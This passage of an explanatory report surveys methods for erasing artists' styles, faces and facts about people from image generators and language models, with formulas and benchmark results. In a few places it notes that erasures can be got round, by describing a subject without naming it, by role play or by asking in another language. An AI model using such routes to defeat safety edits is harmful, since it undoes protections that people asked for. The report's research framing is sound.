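*Unified Concept Editing* does without training altogether. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, treat each grid of cross-attention weights as a table that turns names into visual instructions, and they calculate a new table directly. Let E be the set of names to erase and P the set of names to preserve. For each name cᵢ in E, the developer picks a replacement, such as "art" for "Kelly Mckernan", and looks up what the old weights produce for it, vᵢ* = W_old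 c_art. The new weights W should minimize

Σ over E of ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ over P of ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum is small if the erased names now produce the output for "art". The second is small if the preserved names produce what they did before. Because both are sums of squares, the minimum lies where the derivative with respect to W is zero:

Σ over E of (W cᵢ − vᵢ*) cᵢᵀ + Σ over P of (W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ) cⱼᵀ = 0

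Collecting the terms that contain W gives the formula for the edit:

W = (Σ_E vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_P W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ_E cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_P cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The program does this for the keys and the values in less than a minute, however many names are on the list, but longer lists do more damage to the model's other pictures. The researchers took 1,000 artists, erased some and preserved the rest, then generated pictures for 30,000 captions of everyday photographs. They used CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, to measure how well each picture fitted its caption. The score was 31.3 for the original model, 30.1 after 100 erasures and 21.1 after 500, when a separate measure of image quality had also collapsed. One grid of weights has to satisfy every request at once, and with hundreds of them the compromise makes ordinary pictures worse too.

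### Erasing a hundred people at once

A company that offered erasure to everyone would soon have more than 100 names on its list. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed a method for erasing names in large batches and identified two further problems with earlier edits.

The text encoder lets a name affect the words around it, so the numbers for "photo" are different in "photo of Bill Clinton" and "photo of a person". In one demonstration, researchers replaced the numbers for "puppy" with those for the marker that ends the prompt, and the model still drew a puppy. An edit that covers only the name can therefore leave enough information elsewhere in the prompt to produce the person.

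The other problem concerns people who share a first name. In the early steps of generation, a portrait of Bill Clinton is a vague outline that could become anyone, and his face emerges later. An edit that changes the early steps can therefore also affect Bill Murray.

MACE first uses a formula much like the one above to make the surrounding words produce the keys and values they would produce next to a generic term. For each target, it then has the model generate eight pictures, marks where the person appears, and trains a small add-on that stops those regions from responding to the name. This training concentrates on the later steps of generation. A second formula merges all the add-ons into a single set of weights.

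The researchers chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew recognizably, erased 100 and tried to keep the other 100. They checked the results with a celebrity detector from the company GIPHY, which recognized the erased celebrities in 96.5% of pictures before the edit and 4.3% afterwards. For the celebrities they wanted to keep, recognition fell from 93.9% to 84.6%. When they instead merged the add-ons by simple averaging, without concentrating on the later steps, it fell to 32.2%.

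The MACE researchers also erased 100 artists, but the evidence is less direct. They again used CLIP, this time to measure how well pictures matched prompts such as "Image in the style of" plus the artist's name. The score fell from 29.6 to 22.6 for erased artists and only from 28.9 to 28.6 for the others. ESD-x lowered the score for erased artists further, to 20.9, but also lowered the score for the others to 21.2. MACE performed worse with 100 targets than with 10, and the researchers expect that thousands could be a problem.

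### Scores on UnlearnCanvas

Many recent papers report results on UnlearnCanvas, a collection of pictures of set objects in set styles. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers first fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the collection so it can produce all the styles. They train a classifier on the same collection to recognize styles and objects. Then they erase a style and count how often the classifier still detects it in the model's output.

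*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) gives averages for four methods over ten styles. Three of the methods, EAP, Receler and ACE, are later designs that also retrain the weights to avoid the target.

| Method | Erased style no longer recognized | Other styles still recognized | Objects still recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 95.5% | 81.3% | 85.0% |
| EAP | 95.2% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
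| Receler | 100% | 84.1% | 94.7% |
| ACE | 100% | 98.0% | 95.0% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues improved ESD to 96.1% and EAP to 99.3% by focusing training on the random starting noises that still produced the target. By these figures, the problem looks nearly solved except for the harm to related styles, which the next sections cover.

The benchmark is easier than a real request, however. The model learns each style from an orderly set of examples shortly before the edit, but it would have learned a working painter's style from scattered pictures and captions. Many of the styles are also more like photo filters than anyone's art. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) used ten styles based on the benchmark, including Cartoon, Winter, Bricks and Watercolor, and only one, Van Gogh, belongs to a person.

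The classifier also fails on newer generators. Kumar and colleagues tried it on four unedited models: Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux and two sizes of Infinity. It recognized the requested style in only 2% to 6% of pictures, so a method that did nothing would have scored at least 94%. They replaced it with LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. To check LLaVA, two people looked at 100 pictures and agreed that 89 showed the intended style. LLaVA recognized the style in 84 of those 89, so it seldom misses a style that is present, but the check didn't measure how often it reports a style that is absent.

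Their own method, BLOCK, replaces a narrow layer that the prompt passes through on its way to the image network. The new layer does the same job using a large set of separate features, only 32 of which are active for any token. To erase a target, BLOCK finds the features that are active for the target's name and changes them so that they produce the output of an empty prompt. Preparing a model takes 10 to 100 minutes, and each erasure then takes about a second or less.

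Kumar and colleagues report the share of pictures in which LLaVA no longer finds the style. Turning this around, and adding the figures for the unedited models, gives a clearer picture:

| Model | Style recognized before editing | After Unified Concept Editing | After BLOCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 62.1% | 38.2% | 30.4% |
| Flux | 31.8% | 32.6% | 11.4% |
| Infinity-2B | 38.8% | 31.4% | 13.2% |
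| Infinity-8B | 63.2% | 23.3% | 14.6% |

On Flux, *Unified Concept Editing* has a removal score of 67%, slightly below the 68% that the unedited model would have scored. BLOCK does better everywhere, but on Stable Diffusion 3.5 it only halves recognition.

BLOCK also works better on styles that were used to prepare it. In another test on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the researchers prepared it with prompts for five of the ten styles. It then removed those five in 71% of pictures and the other five in 53%. An obscure painter's style is more likely to be missing from the preparation.

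### Van Gogh and Kelly McKernan

Tests on named artists are closer to what a painter would ask for, but their scores are harder to interpret. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) erased Kelly McKernan's style with five methods and with their own improved version of each. They generated 1,000 pictures per method in McKernan's style and used 960 prompts to check 24 other artists. They again used CLIP to measure how well each picture fit its prompt, and they also measured visual difference.

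When the prompt named McKernan, CLIP scores ranged from 29.7 to 33.3, where lower should mean better erasure. For the artists the models were supposed to keep, they ranged from 28.3 to 29.8. In nine of the ten edited models, pictures matched their prompts better for McKernan than for the other artists. This doesn't show that the edits failed, because the prompts differ, but it suggests that CLIP scores depend mostly on a picture's subject, such as a fox, and very little on whose style it is in. Pham and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that judging a style may require people. They give no score for the unedited model, so we can't tell how much any method removed. The thirteen participants in 2023 still provide better evidence about McKernan.

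Other papers test erasure differently. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) measures how far generated pictures are from real works by Van Gogh and McKernan, and has GPT-5 identify the artist. *ActErase* (2026) uses a style classifier and 50 prompts each for Van Gogh, Leonardo da Vinci and Picasso. Its results for an earlier method, ConceptPrune, depend on how many of the classifier's guesses are counted. The first guess was never the erased artist, but after Picasso was erased, he was still among the first three guesses for 34% of pictures and the first five for 48%. Van Gogh was among the first five for 18% after his own erasure. Judging by this classifier, the edited model no longer drew typical Picassos, but about half of its attempts still had some resemblance to his work.

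### Generators that work like language models

Some newer image generators are autoregressive, which means they produce a picture as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. Infinity, one of these models, predicts the whole picture at increasing levels of detail, while others generate it piece by piece.

*Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) adapts ESD to the second kind of generator. The training target has the same form as before, but uses the model's scores for the next image token instead of predicted noise. A direct translation failed because the model generated one picture with the prompt and another without it. The two soon had little in common, so the difference between their scores no longer isolated what the edit was meant to remove, and the edit ruined pictures in general before it had removed anything. *Obliviate* instead generates one picture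 from the prompt and scores each next token of that picture twice, with and without the prompt.

The method reduced the nudity score of a model called Liquid from 91.6 to 3.2 on prompts designed to get around such edits. It also nearly eliminated brand logos from three models. A style is probably harder to remove than a logo, because it affects every part of the picture. Still, the Infinity results show that editing can reduce a style in at least one type of autoregressive model.

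### Faces

For the politician, the target is a face, which is easier to judge than a style. Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once, including Margot Robbie and Elon Musk, and generated 2,000 pictures from prompts that ranged from a bare name to detailed scenes. A vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rated how closely each picture resembled a reference photograph, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. They used 1,500 prompts to check 15 other celebrities.

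With ESD, resemblance to the erased celebrities fell to 11.8, but the other celebrities scored only 31.7. The researchers then trained ESD on the names in context, pairing "Henry Cavill waving" with the same action by a neutral substitute, so that only the person differed. This lowered the resemblance to 5.5 and raised the other celebrities' score to 46.2. ACE preserved the other celebrities much better, at 76.7, but left a resemblance of 29.5 for the erased ones. Training ACE in the same way reduced the resemblance to 13.5 and barely lowered the other celebrities' score.

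All these edits are designed for users who type a name. Some generators, called identity-conditioned, also accept a photograph of a person and put that face into new scenes. Editing the politician's name out of such a model offers her no obvious protection, because the user supplies the face. Even a model trained without any images of her could put her into a new scene. To make it forget her, the developer would have to train it to respond differently to her face, which would require photographs of her.

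### What the edit does to the influence of her works

ESD learns from pictures that the model generates in response to the name. Kumari and colleagues use generic paintings generated by the model, MACE uses eight generated pictures per person, and *Unified Concept Editing* and BLOCK need only text. None of these methods uses the artist's own paintings. Pham and colleagues, for example, trained with a prompt for a fox in the style of Kelly McKernan, who, they note, never painted one. The edit therefore targets what the model associates with the name, which may come partly from imitators and wrong captions.

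These methods therefore cut or redirect the link between a name and a style but do not remove the effect of the artist's works on the model's weights. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues say they want to erase something the model may have learned from a large and unknown part of its data, not to simulate the removal of known training items.

An edit can suit a painter better than retraining without her works if she mainly wants to stop strangers from imitating her by typing her name. Retraining would leave her students' pictures in the data, whereas an edit acts on everything the model connects with her name, whoever painted it. Efforts to remove nudity showed a similar difference. On a standard set of 4,703 prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced 796 pictures with exposed body parts. Version 2.0, which Stability AI had trained from scratch on filtered data, produced 417, and version 1.4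 after an ESD-u edit produced 134. The filter had presumably missed some pictures, as a search for one painter's works would.

The limits of cutting the link to a name are clearest when the user describes the subject without naming it. Pham and colleagues erased the video game character Mario and then asked for a short, stocky Italian plumber with a red hat, a thick mustache and blue overalls. After *Unified Concept Editing*, images scored 9.6 for resemblance to Mario when simple prompts used his name and 77.3 when the prompt used the description. After ESD, the scores were 9.8 and 48.5. A painter's style may be harder to describe than Mario's clothes, but users can also name one of her students. Later sections cover other ways to recover an erased style.

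ACE did far better, with a resemblance of only 1.4 for the description. Unlike ESD-x, it also constrains what the model predicts without a prompt, so it seems to affect the ability to draw Mario as well as the link to his name. This suppresses Mario more strongly but still doesn't remove him, because ACE doesn't estimate what the weights would have been without the pictures of him. Whatever else the model learned from those pictures, such as how to shade a cartoon face, may well remain.

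An edit that starts from a name also requires the model to associate that name with the artist's style. If a painter's pictures entered the training data without her name in the captions, adding her name to a prompt barely changes the model's prediction. ESD's target is then nearly the same as what the model already predicts, so a thousand rounds of training change almost nothing. The company could truthfully tell her that it had run the edit and that her name does not produce her style, but that was already true before the edit.

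## Removing an author or public figure from a language model

A language model can contain thousands of separate facts about a person, and nobody has a list of them. People who ask Google to remove search results about themselves submit the addresses of the pages they object to. A politician who wants to be removed from a language model cannot do this, because the facts in it have no addresses. Before a company can remove her, somebody has to find out which facts about her its model contains.

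### Finding what a model knows about one person

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduced a test called WikiMem. It represents a fact as a person, a property and a value, such as Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth and Paris. The properties come from Wikidata, a public database. Staufer kept 243 properties that Wikidata records for at least 100 people, including occupation, spouse, blood type and criminal convictions, and produced 5,650 test sentences with blanks for the person and the value.

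To test one fact, the program fills the gap with the true value and then with 100 values that belong to other people. It can't simply pick the sentence that the model rates most probable, since a model may rate Paris above a small town for almost anybody. It therefore also tries scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe", and scores each value by how much the real name helps:

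score(value) = average surprise with scrambled names − surprise with the real name

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. (The full formula also has a term for an unspecified "this person", but it cancels out with the paper's setting.) In an invented example, "Jane Doe was born in Paris" has a surprise of 19, compared with 21 for the scrambled names, while "Jane Doe was born in Lyon" has a surprise of 20, compared with 26. Paris is more probable, but Lyon scores higher because scrambling the name raises the surprise by 6, compared with 2 for Paris. If she was born in Lyon, the test counts that fact as memorized.

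Staufer tried this on 15 models and 200 people, half of them well known. The tests covered only the five most common properties (occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship), with 11 wordings for each. By a strict measure that lowers a model's score for each failed wording, Llama 3.1 8B had memorized 38.8% of the facts about well-known people and 22.4% of those about the rest. When one successful wording was enough, the rate for well-known people exceeded 80% for every property. The looser measure seems more relevant to the politician, since a user needs only one question that works.

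She probably doesn't mind a model giving her occupation, though, and the results don't cover home addresses or health. The tester also needs to know the true answer in advance, so she would have to share her address to find out whether a model has it, and she couldn't use the test to discover a rumor she had never heard.

### Training against a person's texts

Once the company has a collection of texts about the target, the simplest method is gradient ascent, which is training in reverse. It increases the loss on those texts, which is the same quantity as the surprise above, and developers usually combine it with ordinary training on other texts to limit the damage:

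minimize −λ₁ × (average loss on texts to forget) + λ₂ × (average loss on texts to keep)

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes most training-based methods as variations on this pattern.

The loss has no upper limit, because the negative logarithm of a text's probability grows without end as that probability approaches zero. The program can therefore always improve its result by making the text still less probable, and nothing in the first term specifies what the model should produce instead. In an extreme example, *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) used gradient ascent to remove Harry Potter from OPT-1.3B, a small model, which then continued passages from the books by repeating the word "Harry".

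Reverse training, or gradient ascent, also lowers the probability of ordinary words in those texts, and the damage accumulates when many people ask for removal. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama 3 8B for successive removal requests. After only 25 requests, the model's accuracy had dropped sharply on both the material it was supposed to forget and the material it was supposed to keep.

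A milder alternative, negative preference optimization or NPO, compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. If r is the new probability of a text divided by its old probability, NPO minimizes

(2/β) × log(1 + rᵝ)

where β is a constant. This can't fall below zero. Once r is small, making the text even less probable gains almost nothing, so the training eases off instead of pushing until the model breaks.

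The best-known early experiment, *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), gave the model something to produce instead. One of its test prompts begins "When Harry returned to class, he observed his best friends". A model that has read the books would probably continue with Ron and Hermione, and one that hasn't might continue with any two pupils. The researchers wanted the second kind of answer. To find suitable continuations, they trained another copy of the model further on the books and noted which tokens became more probable. They treated these as specific to Harry Potter and steered the targets away from them, and also replaced distinctive names with ordinary ones. They then trained the original model in the usual way to predict the generic text:

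minimize −log P(generic continuation | passage from the book)

This resembles replacing "Van Gogh" with "painting" in an image generator. To test the result, the researchers used GPT-4 to help compile 300 prompts designed to reveal familiarity with the books. GPT-4's grading was too inaccurate when they tried it, so they inspected the final model's answers by hand.

### Disrupting internal representations

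Other methods act on the model's intermediate calculations. Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which later layers use to predict the next token. One common objective pushes the hidden states for the target's texts toward a fixed random direction u and keeps the others where they were:

minimize ‖h_new(x) − c·u‖² for texts to forget + α‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖² for texts to keep

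Here h is the hidden state, c sets how far to push it and α sets how strongly to protect other texts. If this works, the later layers receive noise where they used to receive information about the person. A related approach, representation engineering, adds a steering signal to the hidden states. Both approaches must distinguish passages about the target from passages about similar people, which may produce similar hidden states.

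### Editing stored facts about Jackie Chan

Model editing tries to change only the weights that produce particular facts. Much of a language model's factual knowledge seems to pass through parts of each layer called multilayer perceptrons. Each perceptron has a grid of weights W that works somewhat like a lookup table. It turns a key k, representing something like "Jackie Chan's birthplace", into a value m = Wk that helps the model produce "Hong Kong". Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models*, traced facts about 100 people and found that disabling the perceptrons disrupted recall more than disabling the layers' attention parts.

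Earlier editing methods changed one fact at a time. If a developer uses them to erase everything about Jackie Chan, the edit for his birthplace may push the weights in one direction and the edit for his films in another, so that they partly cancel out and some facts survive. Han and colleagues coordinate the edits as follows:

1. They collect facts about the person from Wikidata, turn them into sentences and have a language model rephrase them.
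2. They record the key at the last token of the name in each sentence and keep the keys that together best cover the variety. About 70 sentences are enough for one person, whereas gradient ascent and NPO need at least 300 examples.
3. For each sentence, they look for a small change to the hidden state that makes an answer like "I don't know" probable. A penalty keeps the altered state close to the average of those for the earlier sentences, so that the edits point the same way.
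4. They calculate the change to the weights that best produces all these alterations while leaving other knowledge alone.

The last step is a least-squares problem much like the one in *Unified Concept Editing*:

Δ = R K_fᵀ (K_r K_rᵀ + K_f K_fᵀ)⁻¹

Δ is the change to W, R contains the alterations from step 3, and K_f contains the keys for the person. K_r contains the keys for knowledge to keep, and the researchers estimate K_r from 100,000 random Wikipedia facts. They spread the change over several layers.

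They tested the method on RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), a benchmark of real public figures. For each person, it has fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial prompts, which try to get around the erasure by, for example, using role play or another language. Other questions cover closely related people and facts. To look for traces of training, the benchmark also compares the model's predictions on texts about the target with its predictions on other texts. It also includes general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Staufer points out that the benchmark covers only famous people and a narrow range of easily checked facts.

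These are the results for Llama 3 8B, averaged over 100 people whom the researchers erased one at a time from separate copies:

| Method | Score on the target (lower is better) | Score on related facts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 79.6 | 90.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 |
| Representation engineering | 34.8 | 42.6 |
| MEMIT, an earlier editing method | 26.6 | 76.4 |
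| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 |
| Han and colleagues' method | 15.9 | 72.2 |
| Instructions in the prompt only | 12.8 | 55.7 |

In-context unlearning has the lowest score, although Han and colleagues describe their own method as the most effective at removing knowledge. In-context unlearning relies on the prompt and doesn't change the model's weights, so a low score can come from suppression alone. Han and colleagues' method does have the best balance between the two columns, and it barely affects general knowledge.

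The effect of the removal also varied by type of question. The score for the target fell from 72 to 9 on simple questions, but only from 88 to 30 on questions that describe the person and ask for the name, and from 46 to 23 on questions in other languages. A user is therefore more likely to get an answer about Jackie Chan by describing him, or by asking in another language, than by asking about him by name in English.

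Han and colleagues also give examples of the edited models' output. One question was what nickname Jackie Chan acquired as a construction worker in Australia. The correct answer is "Jackie", but MEMIT's model gave "The Smiling Assassin" and another edited model gave "The Gasman". Han and colleagues' model responded that it couldn't find any information about a person named Jackie acquiring a nickname there. For a question about his co-stars in the "Three Brothers" films, one earlier method's model still correctly gave Sammo Hung, while theirs responded that it could not verify the names.

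That is an improvement for the politician. An invented nickname is harmless, but an invented diagnosis might be worse for her than the true one. Still, the edit trains the model to decline to answer, and Xu and colleagues point out in their survey that a refusal alone does not show that the information has been removed. The edit also affects the model's answers about other people. When the researchers erased several people in turn from one model, erasing Bruce Lee lowered the score for Jackie Chan from 79 to 57 before they had tried to erase him (the next section covers such damage).

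### Facts that the model can work out

A model may lose a fact and still infer it from others, as with Carlos and the party in Philadelphia. Deep unlearning tries to prevent this by also removing the facts that support the inference. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Ron and Ginny Weasley from Harry Potter. If a company removes the fact that they are siblings but leaves the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly Weasley, the model can easily infer the removed fact.

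The remaining facts form a small graph, in which each line means "is a parent of". The numbers, which are invented, are the model's confidence in each fact:

```
            Arthur
      0.9  /      \  0.6
        Ron        Ginny
      0.8  \      /  0.7
            Molly
```

Two routes lead from Ron to Ginny, one through each parent. Each route depends on two facts, so removing either one breaks it. The company has to remove one fact about Arthur and one about Molly, which gives four possible pairs. Wang and colleagues choose the pair with the lowest total confidence, to preserve the facts the model is most confident in. Here that pair is the two facts about Ginny, which total 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The two facts about Ron total 1.7.

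Mathematicians call this smallest set a minimum cut. The company removes this set and the sibling relation, a total of three facts instead of all five. The model could still name Ron's parents, but not Ginny's.

A real model has many more routes from Ron to Ginny, for instance through their brother Fred. The researchers used the seven books to build a graph of 1,862 characters and other entities with 4,122 relations. To find the routes in a particular model, they prompt it for facts related to Ron, then for facts related to each answer, and so on until they reach Ginny. They also read possible names from the model's hidden states, since its answers may leave out relevant people. A second language model then checks whether the facts along each route imply the target fact, and the researchers discard facts in which the first model's confidence is too low. This left an average of about 20 routes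 for each of 200 target facts in Qwen3.5-27B.

They then removed 100 target facts from each of two models. With gradient ascent, the results were as follows:

| What the researchers removed | Qwen3.5-27B: supporting routes weakened | Qwen3.5-27B: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma4-31B: supporting routes weakened | Gemma4-31B: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
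| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.96 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The training that removed every supporting fact from Gemma ruined the model, which scored zero on a test of general reasoning even though its forgetting looked perfect. Removing the minimum cut avoided this damage and still weakened more routes than removing the targets alone.

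However, a larger number of training examples accounts for about half of the minimum cut's gain on Qwen. The minimum cut used 236 examples, while the simpler method used 100. When the simpler method also used 236, its score rose from 0.80 to 0.87. Forgetting also became less effective with more targets. Averaged over five training methods, the minimum cut scored 0.99 with 50 targets but 0.73 with 200.

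The score measures how much confidence the model has lost in the supporting facts, not whether it can still work out that Ron and Ginny are siblings. The model might do so through a route the search missed, or guess from their shared surname.

A model can often infer a removed fact about a real person from facts about someone else. If it stores the address of a politician's husband and the fact that the couple live together, it can infer her address. To prevent this, the company that makes the model has to remove his address or the fact that they live together, although he may never have asked to be forgotten.

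### The novelist's text, facts and voice

The novelist probably cares more about his text and voice than about facts, but most experiments on removing "authors" test only facts.

A widely used benchmark called TOFU consists of questions about invented authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on the answers and then try to remove some of the authors. One question, from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), is which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in, though she has no books. A model can learn her birthplace and favorite themes from the benchmark, but there is no prose of hers to recite or imitate, so removing her can't show whether a model would also forget an author's voice.

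Even the facts can survive indirectly. In an example from *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), a question describes a forgotten author without naming them. The model could still identify the author after several forgetting methods, but it gave a different name after the paper's own method. A model could likewise identify the novelist if a user describes his plots.

Some studies do test an author's text. The benchmark in *To Forget or Not?* (2024) requires a model to forget copyrighted content but still provide reviews, recommendations and basic information about the work. That boundary would suit the novelist, who presumably wants readers to hear about his books. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) examines whether the usual tests for text are sufficient. The researchers had a model unlearn a fantasy novel, then wrote new sentences that contained information from the novel in very different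 words. Seven common measures showed forgetting on the novel's own text, but for most of them this result did not carry over to the new sentences. The gap appeared in all four repetitions of one experiment, so it was not an accident of a single training run. A company's model could therefore pass a test on the novelist's sentences and still retell his story.

*Who's Harry Potter?* came closer to testing voice, since one of its prompts asks for a short narrative in the style of Harry Potter. But the researchers were looking for knowledge of the fictional world, so a story without wizards could pass even if its sentences sounded just like Rowling's.

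Only one study seems to have measured the removal of writers' style directly. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, on about 500 prompts paired with passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900. Each prompt described a scene and asked for it in the style of the author or work, and the answer was the matching passage in English or modern Dutch translation. They then used NPO to remove about 130 of the passages, which covered all the works of some authors and particular books by others.

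They used another language model, GPT-5-nano, to compare the style of each generated text with that of the original passage. It scored their overall similarity in vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical devices, organization and tone on a five-level scale from 0 (clearly different) to 1 (nearly identical). A separate comparison covered narrative voice, such as the point of view and how close the narrator stays to the characters' thoughts.

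Before fine-tuning, the English model averaged 0.18 on style and narrative voice combined, and the Dutch model averaged 0.08. Fine-tuning raised both scores to almost 1. After unlearning, they fell to between about 0.25 and 0.35, and the models no longer reproduced any of the forgotten passages exactly. Style scores on the passages the models were meant to keep stayed above 0.8.

So NPO removed most of the similarity that fine-tuning had added. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that some of the style survived, which fits the averages, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. They use a statistical test to argue that the models had not returned to their original state, but the detailed results they give compare the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones, and only on passages the models were meant to keep.

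The experiment also probably doesn't isolate voice. After fine-tuning, the models were reciting the passages almost word for word, and a recited passage has the same style as the original. Once a model stops reciting, the similarity in style will fall even if it could still write a new scene in the author's voice. Another problem is that language models produced the translations, so some of the vocabulary and rhythm that Llama learned, and later lost, came from the translator rather than the Dutch authors.

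A better test would ask the model for scenes on subjects the novelist never wrote about. Readers could compare these with his real pages and with pages by similar writers, as the thirteen participants did for Kelly McKernan's pictures. Nobody seems to have done this with a language model after unlearning. Edits that target facts would probably do badly on this test. Han and colleagues base theirs on the last token of the person's name, but a user can paste in a page of the novelist's prose and ask the model to continue it without typing his name. The edit would then have very little to act on.

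## What else is lost when one person is erased

Erasing Bruce Lee from a language model made it worse at answering questions about Jackie Chan. Image generators have similar losses. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to erase Pikachu, a yellow cartoon character, from Stable Diffusion and then asked for photos of bananas. The unedited model drew a recognizable banana eight times out of ten. The edited models did so between one and six times, and one of them got the color wrong.

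A model uses many of the same weights for all kinds of yellow things, even ones as different as Pikachu and bananas. Researchers call this sharing entanglement. A painter has much more than a color in common with others. She might share a palette with her teacher, brushwork with her movement, and subjects with anyone who has photographed a harbor. An edit that pushes the model away from whatever it associates with her name may push it away from all of these.

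### Measuring the damage

Researchers first have to decide who counts as a neighbor, which is a person, style or fact close to the target that the model should keep. *PRMU* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, scores each candidate like this:

score = same occupation + same nationality − gap in birth year − gap in popularity + visual similarity

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and the five people with the highest scores become the target's neighbors. For the politician, these would be colleagues of about her age and fame, and probably not her husband, although a model may have learned more facts that connect her to him.

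Forgetting a person also requires a boundary between the facts to remove and the facts to keep. In an example from *RWKU* (2024), a model that forgets Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. That seems reasonable, even though King created the character.

The usual measure of damage is a simple difference. Let G₀(B) be how often the original model succeeds in producing B, and G_A(B) how often it succeeds after someone has erased A:

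damage to B = G₀(B) − G_A(B)

Researchers measure this damage separately for neighbors and for unrelated content, such as everyday photographs. For language models, they often measure how much the loss rises on text the model should keep. These figures mean little without knowing how much the model forgot, because an edit that does nothing causes no damage. The fairest comparisons therefore hold the amount of forgetting fixed.

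The unedited model may also be too strict a standard for judging an edited one. If a model learned to imitate the painter's students partly from her own canvases, a model retrained without those canvases would be slightly worse at imitating the students. That loss would be a proper consequence of removing them. The studies of image generators below compare edited models with the original, so they don't show whether a loss is of this kind or a mistake in the edit.

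### How far the damage spreads

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, measured how erasing one concept from Stable Diffusion damages others. They tested 25 concepts, five each of dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and pieces of equipment. They erased one at a time, used the edited model to generate 500 pictures of each of the 25, and counted how often an image classifier's top five guesses included the right answer. The results form a graph in which an arrow from A to B shows how much erasing A damages B.

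Most of the strong effects stay within a group. Erasing the English springer, a spaniel, made the model much worse at drawing other dogs but hardly affected most of the rest. Erasing A can also hurt B more than erasing B hurts A. The oboe and the bell cote, a small structure that holds church bells, suffered whatever the researchers erased. The original model had drawn these two recognizably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for the others.

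That last pattern is worrying for little-known artists. If it holds for styles, the artists whom a model can only just imitate would lose a little more each time somebody else asked for erasure. But it rests on two things out of 25, and nobody seems to have tested it on artists. (In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile pair was the bell cote and the projector.)

Bui and colleagues also erased Van Gogh and Taylor Swift, and of the 25 concepts they checked, only the two fragile ones were much affected. This is weak evidence that artists can be erased safely, because none of the 25 is a painter or a singer.

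*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found that the damage to everyday objects was also greatest close to the target. Across six editing methods, accuracy on everything the models should have kept fell from about 92% to between 53% and 67%.

Erasing an artist's style seems to damage other subjects almost evenly, while erasing an object does more damage to those near it. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification*, measured the damage to 24 other subjects for each erased target, with eight near the target, eight at a middle distance and eight far away. If damage spread evenly, each group would take a third of it. When the target was an object, the near group took 39% and the far group 29%. When it was a style, the figures were 35% and 33%.

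To find out why, they copied each of the edited model's 16 cross-attention layers into the original, one at a time, and measured how much of the target each one removed. The most effective layer accounted for 72% of the total effect for celebrities, 26% for objects and 21% for artists' styles. Faces seem to depend on a few layers, while styles depend on many, which the model also needs for other things. Objects are much closer to styles than to faces. Erasing a person's face may therefore do less damage to the rest of what the model can draw.

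### Similar artists, nearby words and stars

Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tested the neighbors a painter would care about most. They erased an artist and asked for pictures in the style of similar ones, such as Cézanne after erasing Van Gogh, or Mary Cassatt after erasing Degas. CLIP then classified the results, which cover 15 artists:

| Method | Erased artist still recognized | Similar artists still recognized |
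|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 72.3% | 69.0% |
| *Unified Concept Editing* | 21.1% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 20.2% | 49.2% |
| ESD | 15.1% | 40.3% |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.5% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.7% | 22.8% |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, so those that removed the artist more thoroughly also did more damage to the model's imitation of similar artists. Some gaps in the first column are too small to mean much, but the overall pattern is clear. Receler, the most effective method, removed two thirds of the model's ability to imitate artists it was not meant to erase.

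Moon and colleagues tested for a wider range of losses, including ones that a comparison of artists would miss. They chose 33 targets, including ten celebrities and ten art styles, and found the 100 dictionary words, mostly ordinary nouns, that CLIP places closest to each target. They generated ten pictures for each word and counted how many matched it. The table below gives the results for five of the seven methods.

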